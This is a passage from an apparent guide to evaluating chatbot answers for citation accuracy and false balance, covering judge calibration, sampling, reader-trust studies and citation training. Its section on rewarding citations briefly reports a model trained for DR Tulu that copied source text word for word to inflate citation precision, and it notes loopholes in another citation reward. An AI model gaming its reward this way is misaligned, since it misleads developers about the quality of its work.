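Agreement between two models used as judges doesn't show that either is right, because both can make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items, and Ding and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. The models' kappa was 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. On answers from AI search engines, the dataset closest to the sample answer, the models' kappa with each other rose to 0.90, but their labels still differed from the human ones.

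Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is a poor stand-in for citation quality, whether it is judged yes or no or with a third option for partial support, because it compares a statement only with the source it cites. Their method also considers the user's question, the rest of the answer and everything the search returned. Suppose a chatbot finds both the Supreme Court's judgment and a blog post about it, and cites the blog. An entailment check passes the citation if the blog describes the ruling correctly. A method that considers all the search results can detect that the chatbot passed over the better source. Xu and colleagues report that the automatic version of their method correlates strongly with human ratings of citations.

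With finer scales, however, raters disagree about neighbouring grades. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had two people and GPT-5.4 rate citations from 1 to 5. Most disagreements, including those between the two people, were between adjacent scores, such as 1 and 2. The researchers also grouped the scores into no support, partial support and full support, which removes disagreements between 1 and 2. The comparison covered only 50 examples.

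### How many claims to check

Suppose a tester expects about 30% of claims to lack support and wants an estimate within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of claims needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.05, n = 3.8416 × 0.21 ÷ 0.0025, or about 323 claims. A tester who cannot estimate the rate should use p = 0.50, which gives 385 claims.

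The formula assumes the claims are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. If a chatbot relies on one bad page, several of its claims may fail together. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims taken from each answer and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With four claims per answer and r = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the tester needs about 517 claims from 130 answers. Taking one claim from each of 323 answers would give the same precision, with fewer claims to check but more answers to collect.

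ISD's results show why the margin matters. Each model answered 150 voting questions in English. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, give or take about five points. Muse Spark, Meta's model, did so 61% of the time, give or take about eight. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than Muse Spark, but the order of the four weakest models, which scored between 61% and 66%, could be chance. The real margins are probably wider, because seven of the 15 questions for each state were the same in every state.

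A large sample can't make up for an unrepresentative choice of questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because they had recent rule changes and lawsuits, and warn that their results don't estimate nationwide performance. Someone who wants to estimate a chatbot's everyday failure rate should draw questions at random from those people actually ask.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

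An automated judge misses some unsupported claims and wrongly flags some supported ones, and these errors rarely cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For unsupported claims, it is:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

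Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and flags 15% of all claims. The true rate of unsupported claims is then (0.15 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%.

An example with 1,000 claims shows why. If 71 are unsupported, the judge catches 57 of them but also flags 93 of the 929 supported claims, for 150 flags in all. More than 60% of the flags are wrong, although the judge seems fairly good. With a very bad chatbot, the judge's figure would be too low. If half of the claims were unsupported, it would flag only 45% of all claims.

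Testers have to estimate the judge's two error rates by having people label some of the claims, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they measured the 80% on 100 unsupported claims and the 10% on 100 supported ones. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a range of 0% to about 15% for the true rate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because most claims are supported. Labelling 500 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow the range to about 2% to 12%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few claims of each type first, then using the results to decide which type needs more.

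The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the fraction's denominator, which is 0.70 in the example. In one test, the denominator for a judge marking biology exam answers was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another. Dividing by 0.09 turns an error of one percentage point in the observed rate into an error of about 11 points.

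People should also label some claims from every chatbot in a comparison, because a judge's error rates can differ between chatbots. Suppose two chatbots both have a true rate of 7%, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the first one's supported claims and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer sentences. Using the first chatbot's error rates for both would give the second a corrected rate of about 14%, twice its true rate. In Fiedler's biology test, reusing one model's error rates put the worse model ahead, with an error margin that made the result look certain.

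### What a failure rate counts

In May 2026, the company Forum AI published results from its news benchmark, NewsBench. *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts put to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. About 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star.

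The two figures are compatible because an answer needed only one fault to count towards the 90%. At least 54% of the election answers must have failed for bias or sources alone, without a factual error. A newspaper could accurately report either that nine in ten answers were flawed or that almost two in three had no factual errors. Forum AI's announcement doesn't include separate figures for bias and sources in the election answers, so readers can't tell which fault was most common. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality, and about 15% cited foreign state-controlled media.

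Counting answers with at least one error also penalises longer answers. If 2% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 10% of its five-claim answers and 33% of its 20-claim answers will contain an error. Forum AI found at least one error in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. Differences in length might explain some of that gap, and an error rate per claim would help show how much.

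Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of its experts 86% of the time. That figure isn't enough to correct the results, because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. Suppose the judges and experts disagree about factual errors in 14% of the election answers. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 22%, if every disagreement is a false alarm, to 50%, if every one is a missed error, compared with the reported 36%. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* acknowledges that experts can reasonably disagree and says Forum AI sends the hardest cases back to people.

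Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since alarming results could help it sell its services. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that the company charges a monthly fee to evaluate AI systems and offers AI companies data for training them. Some of its experts own shares in it, and its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, a competitor of the four chatbots in the test. These interests are a good reason to publish the underlying data, which Anthropic asked to see, though they don't make the figures wrong.

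Tests by non-profit organisations have the same problem with definitions. ISD rated 29% of English answers about voting as incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. It judged that 12% could mislead voters and 6% were inaccurate. The 12% excludes incomplete answers, even though ISD defines "incomplete" to include answers that could lead someone to miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

The public affairs firm Dewey Square Group also studied answers to voting questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% could mislead a voter. ISD treated every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, while Dewey Square Group judged separately whether an answer could mislead. The two studies found similar rates of outdated or inaccurate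 answers, but their figures for misleading answers differ by a factor of two.

### Agreement between raters and repeated runs

Before people label answers for a test, two of them should rate the same sample without seeing each other's scores. Raw agreement can be misleading here too. If each rater marks a random 10% of answers as failing, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 91% agreement would give a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. If the raters often disagree, they should clarify the instructions before anyone uses their labels to test a judge.

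The sample also has to be large enough. ISD used a language model to grade 600 replies to leading questions, and analysts checked 5% of the grades, or about 30. Even if all 30 were correct, the model could still have misgraded about one reply in ten overall.

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same prompt. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on settings meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different outputs. They also cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, which matters more than a change in wording.

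The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the 22 questions its team has annotated by hand. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly contradicted itself over time, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking each question once, as ISD did, can't show whether a chatbot is wrong about a deadline every day or only on some days.

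Asking 300 questions once each usually gives a better estimate of an overall rate than asking 100 questions three times, because answers to the same question tend to share the same faults. Repeats are more useful for checking one specific point, such as whether a chatbot mentions the Supreme Court's ruling. If it mentions the ruling in six runs out of ten, many readers will still not learn of it.

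The account used for testing can also affect the answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT with its memory of past conversations on and off. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but the structure of its answers differed significantly when memory was on. ISD tested without memory or earlier conversations, and reached five of its six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which can lack the instructions and safeguards of the public apps. Testers who want to know what readers see should repeat part of the test in the apps, using accounts with some history.

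## Judging how far a fault misleads readers

If 15% of a chatbot's answers contain faults, the harm may be small when the faults are broken links but large when they are missing court rulings. Judging the harm requires evidence about what readers notice, check and end up believing. Researchers have directly tested how links in chatbot answers affect readers. The experiments on balance used news articles, expert comments and film reviews, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference.

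### Whether bad links still raise trust

Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 US adults in spring 2024 for the larger of two experiments in *Human Trust in AI Search*. Participants read real answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and these ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7. The 785 people who saw links gave scores 0.09 points higher than the 814 who read the same answers without links.

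In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. People spent longest on their first answer, but those whose first answer had a bad link still trusted that answer about as much as everyone else trusted theirs.

This result is more certain for broken links than for irrelevant ones. A broken link is unlikely to reduce trust by more than about 0.05 points. Only two questions had an irrelevant link, and for those the margin of error allows a loss of up to 0.14 points, which would more than cancel the benefit of having links. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how readers react when every link is bad.

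Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation mistakenly included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still raised trust in the answer, even though the article's title showed that it was about deflation.

Links had no detectable effect on trust for six of the nine questions, including those on gun control, immigration and climate change. People may already have firm views on such subjects, so the average effect of 0.09 could overstate how much links affect trust in an answer about a bitter dispute like the one over demolitions in India.

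*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from a smaller experiment. This Ding team is not the one that tested automatic scorers. In the experiment, 303 people asked a chatbot built on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no links, some one and some five. For part of the group, software took the links at random from other participants' questions.

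Links raised trust by 0.39 points, and one link raised it about as much as five did. Random links reduced that gain by 0.27 points, so trust was still about 0.13 points higher than with no links. The reduction means some participants noticed something was wrong, perhaps because all the links they saw were irrelevant, whereas Li and Aral changed only one link per answer.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that trust rose even with random links, but the evidence for this is thin. They report no test of the remaining 0.13 points across all answers. When participants had checked a random link, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without links. Ding and colleagues also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Li and Aral's main analysis has a similar weakness,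 but they tested for it by repeatedly reshuffling participants among the groups. A gain from links as large as theirs appeared by chance in only about 3% of the reshuffles.

Links raised readers' trust only slightly in both experiments, by about 1.5% of the trust scale's range in Li and Aral's experiment and 4% in the smaller one. The more worrying result is that a bad link does so little to make readers suspicious.

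Readers respond to warnings they can see without clicking. Li and Aral coloured statements green if they had valid references and orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that green meant Google Search had found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or none. This highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange passages scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours.

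### How often readers open the sources

Ding and colleagues logged mouse movements and found that participants checked a link in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. A "check" meant holding the mouse over the link long enough to see the web address, so participants probably read the linked page even less often. About 42% of the people who saw links checked at least one during the session.

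Trust in the answers was lower among people who checked more. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or what they found may have made them suspicious. Finding a random link didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's next answers, so readers may not become more careful after seeing one bad citation.

Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating buttons. People shown links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than people who weren't. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, that is about one link click for every three answers, and the difference shrank as people worked through the questions.

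Participants in both groups knew their task was to judge answers, which probably made them more careful than usual. The figure is much lower in everyday browsing. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

People expect to click far more often than that. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for Google's conversational AI Mode. Stated intentions aren't directly comparable with click rates per visit, but when they differ this much, browsing records are the better guide to what people do.

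The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, published the survey as part of a study of AI's effect on its members. They lose income when readers don't click, so the AOP has a reason to emphasise low figures, but the figures in the independent records are even lower.

A reviewer should therefore judge a fault by its effect on someone who reads only the answer. In the citation scoring, the sample answer's first link led to an invented BBC article that reported the Supreme Court's ruling. A reader who opened it would learn that the answer's last sentence was wrong, but by any of these figures most readers wouldn't.

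### What an outlet's name adds

Readers who don't open links may still notice which outlet an answer cites. In the AOP's survey of 1,000 people, trust in an answer closely followed trust in the outlet it cited. More than 90% of people who completely trusted the source trusted the answer, compared with about 25% of those who were neutral about the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it (Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*).

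These figures serve the interests of the AOP, which argues that publishers lend chatbots their credibility and get too little in return. They also show only a correlation. Someone who trusts the BBC completely may be trusting in general, and might have believed the same answer without the BBC's name. To test whether the name itself makes a difference, an experiment would have to show comparable groups of people the same answer attributed to different outlets.

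Interviews suggest that some readers do use names this way. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which twenty people talked about using AI for news. They scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the *New York Times*, often without clicking. Participants said that because they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI told them.

That reasoning fails when the outlet never made the claim, as when Gemini listed SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics. The reader then gives the claim undeserved credibility, and the outlet may lose readers' trust. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for the BBC, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained an error. The BBC, which paid for the survey, has its own reputation to protect. The question was also hypothetical, and people may never find out that a summary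 was wrong.

None of these studies compares "critics say" with a named critic. A simple, direct test would show half the participants the sample answer's "Critics argue that they target Muslims" and the other half the same claim credited to Amnesty International. It would then ask everyone how well founded they thought the claim was and whether they thought anyone had investigated it. If 50% of one group and 60% of the other believed somebody had investigated, the test would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

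Until someone reports a test of how vague attribution affects what readers believe, the main argument against it is that readers can't look up a source identified only as "critics".

### Two opposing comments and the impression of disagreement

The clearest evidence on false balance comes from *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016). Koehler showed 393 people in the United States one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. One was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% agreed while 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, including one about the minimum wage.

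Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who didn't. Participants knew how Koehler had chosen the comments, and the percentages were on the same screen.

The comments still made readers perceive less agreement among the experts on the near-unanimous statements, but hardly changed their view of the split ones. Readers were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain (partial η² = 0.028).

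In three similar experiments on film reviews, about 740 people in all saw how many critics had liked each film, and some also read extracts from the best and worst reviews. Those who read the extracts distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre films, with effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The effect was largest when Koehler had participants rate each extract, which forced them to read it. Readers may pay the same close attention to an answer that consists of little more than two opposing positions.

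Koehler suggests three explanations. People may forget that someone chose the dissenter for dissenting. They may see two opposing comments, picture two camps, and guess that each holds about half the experts. Or the conflict may make them less sure of everything. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but all three could apply to "supporters say" followed by "critics argue".

He measured what readers thought the experts believed, but didn't test whether the comments changed readers' own views of the carbon tax. A person can overestimate disagreement among economists and still support the tax. In the sample answer, though, the mistaken impression would itself be the harm, because whether Indian law has settled the matter is part of what the reader wants to know.

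Not all the earlier studies that Koehler reviews found the effect. In a 2004 experiment, adding a disagreeing expert to a newspaper article had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In a 2012 experiment, conflicting articles increased uncertainty about one issue and reduced it about another. False balance can mislead readers, but a two-sided paragraph doesn't necessarily do so.

### Whether a statement of the evidence corrects it

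Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested false balance on climate change in three experiments. Reading a contrarian view lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, even when the view of most scientists appeared beside it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* notes that this happened whatever the source of the contrarian view. A chatbot therefore can't rely on readers to discount a dissenter who lacks expertise.

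Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which describes where most experts stand. Their estimates did not fall in this way and in some cases rose. This seems to contradict Koehler, whose readers had the exact percentages and were still misled.

The difference may come from what each study compared. All of Koehler's participants saw the percentages, so he measured the added effect of the two comments, not how far they would have misled people without the percentages. A statement of the evidence could correct most of the false impression the comments create and still leave readers with a less accurate picture than the statement alone would. The form may matter too, since a sentence about where scientists stand is easier to absorb than a table. Koehler's participants perceived about as much agreement whether the table came before or after the comments.

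Broader evidence supports stating a consensus plainly. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* is a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food. It found that a single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree.

These experiments concern scientists, and a single court ruling may be easier to convey than a consensus. The sample answer reports neither. Its readers see two sides without learning where the law stands, so they are closer to the people who read the contrarian articles without a correction than to those who read Koehler's comments with the percentages attached.

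### Disputes left unresolved

The communication researcher Raymond Pingree studied a different harm. He reports in Ohio State University's *Passive News Reports May Lead Readers To Feel They Can't Find* (2011) that people became more doubtful of their own ability to find the truth in politics after reading an article that listed competing claims without indicating which was right. Such readers may hold no false belief about the dispute and still be worse off, because people who think they can't find the truth have little reason to look for it.

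A later experiment by Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking*, compared "he said, she said" articles with ones that resolved the factual disputes. Resolving the disputes could correct readers' beliefs, and it made the articles seem better and more informative. But it made readers with little interest in the issues less confident that they could find the truth. Pingree had earlier found that passive reporting also damaged this confidence.

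The American Press Institute, summarising the 2014 experiment, adds that uninterested readers found politics more complicated after reading an article that resolved the disputes. It recommends testing disputes in which the facts clearly favour one side, which suggests that the article in the experiment found each party right about something. That can be more confusing than learning that a court has ruled. The result supports keeping corrections short, but it is a weak reason to omit them, since even readers who find a subject boring need to know what the law is.

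People who ask a chatbot about a dispute have usually chosen the subject, so they may resemble the interested readers more than the uninterested ones. This is a guess, because neither of Pingree's studies used chatbot answers.

### Reasons to think readers cope

Many people already know that chatbots make mistakes. The twenty people in the Northwestern interviews understood that the answers weren't perfect, but all preferred them to going directly to a news publisher. Participants used chatbots to orient themselves and still went to established outlets for deeper research or high-stakes stories. CJR also cites interviews with 53 people by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, who liked being able to tailor the information and ask follow-up questions.

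If most readers behave this way, a vague answer does less damage than the experiments imply, because readers treat it as a starting point. But both studies were small and relied on people's own accounts of their habits. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes also doesn't help a reader spot one in a particular answer, since a phrase like "its legality is debated" doesn't look like a mistake. Participants in the Northwestern study described AI platforms as less biased than publishers, and readers with that impression might be slow to suspect that an even-toned answer leaves something out.

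Two-sided answers also have advantages. Stray and colleagues found that people liked them almost as much as answers that agreed with them. People can't learn from an answer they reject as partisan, so this finding is a reason to present both sides on questions of value.

In a 1999 review of experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages which raised the opposing argument and answered it were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised the opposing argument without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible overall. A chatbot shouldn't try to persuade anyone on a question of value, but the lesson applies to settled facts. If a chatbot mentions a rejected view, it serves readers better by explaining why the view is rejected than by leaving it unanswered.

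### A severity scale

The scale has four levels, which assume that the reader believes the answer and opens no links.

| Level | What the reader probably takes away |
|---|---|
| 1. Slight | The right conclusion, with a source that is harder to check |
| 2. Moderate | A fair idea of the facts, but no way to judge who makes a claim or how good the grounds for it are |
| 3. Serious | A wrong impression of the dispute or of who suffers from it, which a curious reader could correct with an obvious follow-up question |
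| 4. Severe | A false belief about an essential fact, with nothing in the answer to raise doubt |

Before choosing a level, the reviewer should write down the wrong conclusion the reader would draw. It should be specific enough for a second person to dispute, such as "The reader will think no court has ruled" rather than "the answer lacks context". A fault moves up one level if the reader is likely to act on that conclusion soon, for example by letting an appeal deadline pass.

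The overall rating is the rating of the worst fault. Adding up the levels would make four slight faults count as much as one severe fault, and a chatbot could then improve its rating by tidying its links while still leaving out the ruling.

The strength of the evidence should have a separate column, because how closely a fault has been studied doesn't show how much harm it does. Researchers have studied links more closely than vague attribution partly because software can swap links easily.

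| Fault in the sample answer | Level | Evidence from AI answers | Evidence from news articles and expert comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 3 leads to a page about a railway station | Slight | Experiments: a bad link does little to warn readers | None needed |
| "The BBC and other outlets" | Slight | A survey and interviews: readers borrow trust from outlets | None used |
| "Supporters" and "critics" without names | Moderate | No direct comparison in these studies | No direct comparison in these studies |
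| Both positions without evidence | Moderate | None used | Unresolved claims can make readers doubt that they can find the truth |
| "Properties" hides the relatives who lose their homes | Serious | None used | None used |
| "Its legality is debated", with no mention of the 2024 ruling | Severe | None used | Opposing comments make agreement seem weaker |

Citing the railway page is only a slight fault because page 2 supports the same sentence. If the railway page were the only source for a claim that the court had allowed punitive demolitions, the fault would be severe. Severity therefore depends on the particular error rather than its type.

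The two moderate ratings are the most debatable. A reader might take "critics argue" to mean that the charge of targeting Muslims is only an opinion, even though Amnesty documented demolitions and interviewed survivors. A reviewer who expects that reaction could reasonably choose "serious" instead. The proposed test, which compares wording that names the critic with wording that doesn't, would help decide which rating is right.

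The severe rating depends less on the experiments than it may seem to, because a reader clearly can't learn of the ruling from an answer that omits it. It is uncertain how many readers would go further and conclude that no court has ruled. Koehler's results make that more plausible, but he tested economists' opinions on a screen that also showed the true percentages. Someone could measure this for the sample by asking readers afterwards whether India's Supreme Court had decided the question, with "don't know" as an option.

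Replacing the last sentence with one about the ruling would lower the sample's overall rating from severe to serious, even if link 3 still led to the railway station. To rate below serious, the answer would also have to mention that people who haven't been accused of a crime become homeless because of the demolitions.

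## Writing and training better-sourced answers

The sample answer can include the missing facts and still be short. The new version below draws on the Supreme Court's 2024 judgment, Amnesty International's 2024 report, and the court's July 2026 orders.

### The sample answer rewritten

1. "India's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not demolish homes as punishment, partly because relatives accused of nothing lose them too." (Link: the judgment)
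2. "The states involved denied punishing anyone, and Solicitor General Tushar Mehta told the court that most of the houses broke building laws." (Link: the judgment)
3. "Amnesty International says officials targeted Muslims, sparing nearby Hindu-owned properties in Gujarat and Madhya Pradesh." (Link: Amnesty's report)
4. "In July 2026 the Supreme Court asked High Courts to decide whether officials had broken the ruling in particular cases." (Link: the orders)

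The ruling comes first, with its court and year, because it settles the legal part of the question, which was described as "debated" in the sample. The first sentence also uses "homes" instead of "properties" and includes the relatives.

The second sentence names the states and their lawyer instead of "supporters". It has to keep the word "most" because Mehta didn't tell the court that every house broke the law. The third sentence names Amnesty instead of "critics", and its comparison with neighbouring properties gives readers a reason for the charge.

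The last sentence states what is still in dispute. An earlier suggestion was to write that High Courts "are now hearing" the claims, but giving a date is safer because the sentence stays true even if some courts have already ruled.

The new version drops the credit to the BBC, the word "controversial" and the claim that demolitions deter crime. Dropping the deterrence claim is a loss, since it is the main argument for changing the law. None of the three documents names an official who makes that argument with evidence, so a chatbot with room for a fifth sentence should search for one.

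| Check | Sample answer | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides | Presents settled law as open | States the law, then the dispute over particular cases |
| Who holds each view | Unnamed groups or an outlet's name | Named speakers and bodies, with linked documents |
| Arguments | No reasons for either charge or defence | A reason for each side |
| Essential facts | ½ out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Citation recall and precision | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
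| Worst fault | Severe | Moderate |
| Length | 40 words | 80 words |

The answer is rated moderate because it presents Mehta's argument without an example, leaves out whether the Hindu-owned properties were also unlawful, and omits the moral case for demolition.

The new version is twice as long as the sample, but most of the improvement fits within the sample's 40-word length: "India's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not demolish homes as punishment. In 2026 it sent disputed cases to High Courts. The states deny punishing anyone and say most buildings were illegal. Amnesty International says officials targeted Muslims." This includes three of the four essential facts. The new version's other 40 words add the fourth, about the relatives, along with Mehta's name and Amnesty's evidence.

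### Choosing the passages before writing

A person rewriting the sample would find the passages first and then write sentences from them. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had a language model work in the same order:

1. The model copies the relevant passages out of the source documents.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
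3. It writes each sentence from its group, taking account of the sentences before it. The group then serves as the citation.

They compared this with Gao and colleagues' method, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. In question answering, human raters found that the citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences, compared with 87.6% for Gao and colleagues' method. Each check took 35 seconds instead of 59, because the raters had much less text to read. The answers were slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.7.

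For summaries of several documents, checking was also faster, but full support fell from 89.3% to 79.9%. The model still had access to the text around its chosen passages and sometimes used details from it. Readers could often find the missing support in the same sentence as the cited passage or an adjacent one. The method itself is slower and needs more computation because each step requires a separate call to the model.

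These percentages come from a Gemini model released in 2023, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the rates. The method also depends heavily on its first step, because if the model doesn't select the passage about the Supreme Court's ruling, the later steps have no material on it.

### Citing the exact words

More recently, Yeginbergen and colleagues had models follow each claim with a document's identifier and the exact words that support the claim. They tried three ways of getting the quotation right. The simplest was to ask for it in the prompt. The second restricted the model's choice of each next word so that it could only copy from the document. The third let the model write freely, then used software to replace slightly wrong quotations with the closest passage in the document.

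Models were generally better at finding the right document than the right passage. With only a prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 33.9 out of 100 for documents and 12.8 for passages on a set of general questions. Correcting the quotations afterwards raised these scores to 81.0 and 61.9. Correction helped less elsewhere. On biomedical questions, it raised Qwen's passage score from 6.2 to 24.2 but lowered that of another model, Gemma-3-12B, from 28.8 to 20.9.

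A chatbot can quote a source exactly and still choose the wrong passage. On the general questions, correcting Qwen's quotations made them slightly less similar in meaning to the claims they followed. The models also favoured documents that came first, and on the biomedical questions 81.8% of citations went to the first two of five. A chatbot with the same bias could miss a court judgment that appeared fourth in its search results.

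### Rewarding supported citations

Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring system gives each a reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the result depends on what the scoring system rewards.

An early example, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), used separate rewards for different qualities of an answer. Citation recall and precision rose consistently, and the separate rewards worked better than a single overall reward in almost every comparison.

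More recent designs are stricter about which statements earn credit. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) splits a question into small facts and counts a fact only if a cited web page supports it, so even a true statement earns no credit if its link doesn't support it. The supported facts must then form a chain that leads to the final answer.

A citation reward can have loopholes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on whether the sources support the answer's statements and 40% on format. If both parts run from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support none of its statements could still earn 0.4. Under its instructions, the judge also counts a statement as fully supported if the source contains "most information" in that statement, so a sentence with one wrong date might pass.

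Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) report the largest measured gain in *DR Tulu*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write long research reports, and reinforcement learning raised its citation precision by 25.2 percentage points and recall by 20.0 on questions about scientific literature. The training included a citation reward, but that reward may not explain the gain, because the model performed about equally well with and without it when the researchers ran part of the training both ways.

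They attribute the gains to the other part of the reward, a list of requirements for each question. A model writes the first list from search results and adds to it during training when answers contain new facts or tricks. One trick was copying source text word for word to raise citation precision, which the list could then penalise. This resembles listing the essential facts before reading an answer, except that a model writes the list.

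The citation reward may still have helped keep citations accurate. The researchers switched it off after 650 training steps because it slowed the work and no longer improved results. Citation quality later fell, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 of the 4,000 steps.

### Political Consistency Training

Citation rewards don't address whether a model treats opposing sides alike. Phan and colleagues, who devised the Sentiment and Helpfulness Consistency scores, also propose a way to improve them. Their method, Political Consistency Training, has five steps:

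1. They take about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and a language model picks out roughly 500 with a clear left and right side in American or Western politics.
2. From these they make 500 one-sided requests, which ask how good or bad something is, and 500 open ones, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi".
3. For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two reference answers that sound neutral, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant.
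4. The model in training answers the requests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the answers using two sets of instructions. As the helpfulness judge, it scores answers to one-sided requests from 0 to 5. As the sentiment judge, it places answers to open requests on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left reference) to 5 (as right-wing as the right one), and separately scores their usefulness from 0 to 2.
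5. Software converts the scores into rewards, and training makes the better answers more likely.

For an open request, the reward is the points for balance multiplied by the points for usefulness:

| Answer | Balance points | Usefulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with evidence and a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with evidence and a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
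| Balanced and detailed, but concludes only that the debate continues | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with evidence and a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced list of both sides, with no evaluation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the points matters most in the last row. If they were added, the empty list would score 4, the same as the strongly slanted but useful answer. As a reply to an open request, the sample answer would probably score zero because it lists two sides and ends by calling the practice controversial.

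The helpfulness judge also penalizes answers without specific evidence, giving them a reward of at most −0.5 on a scale from −4 to 2.

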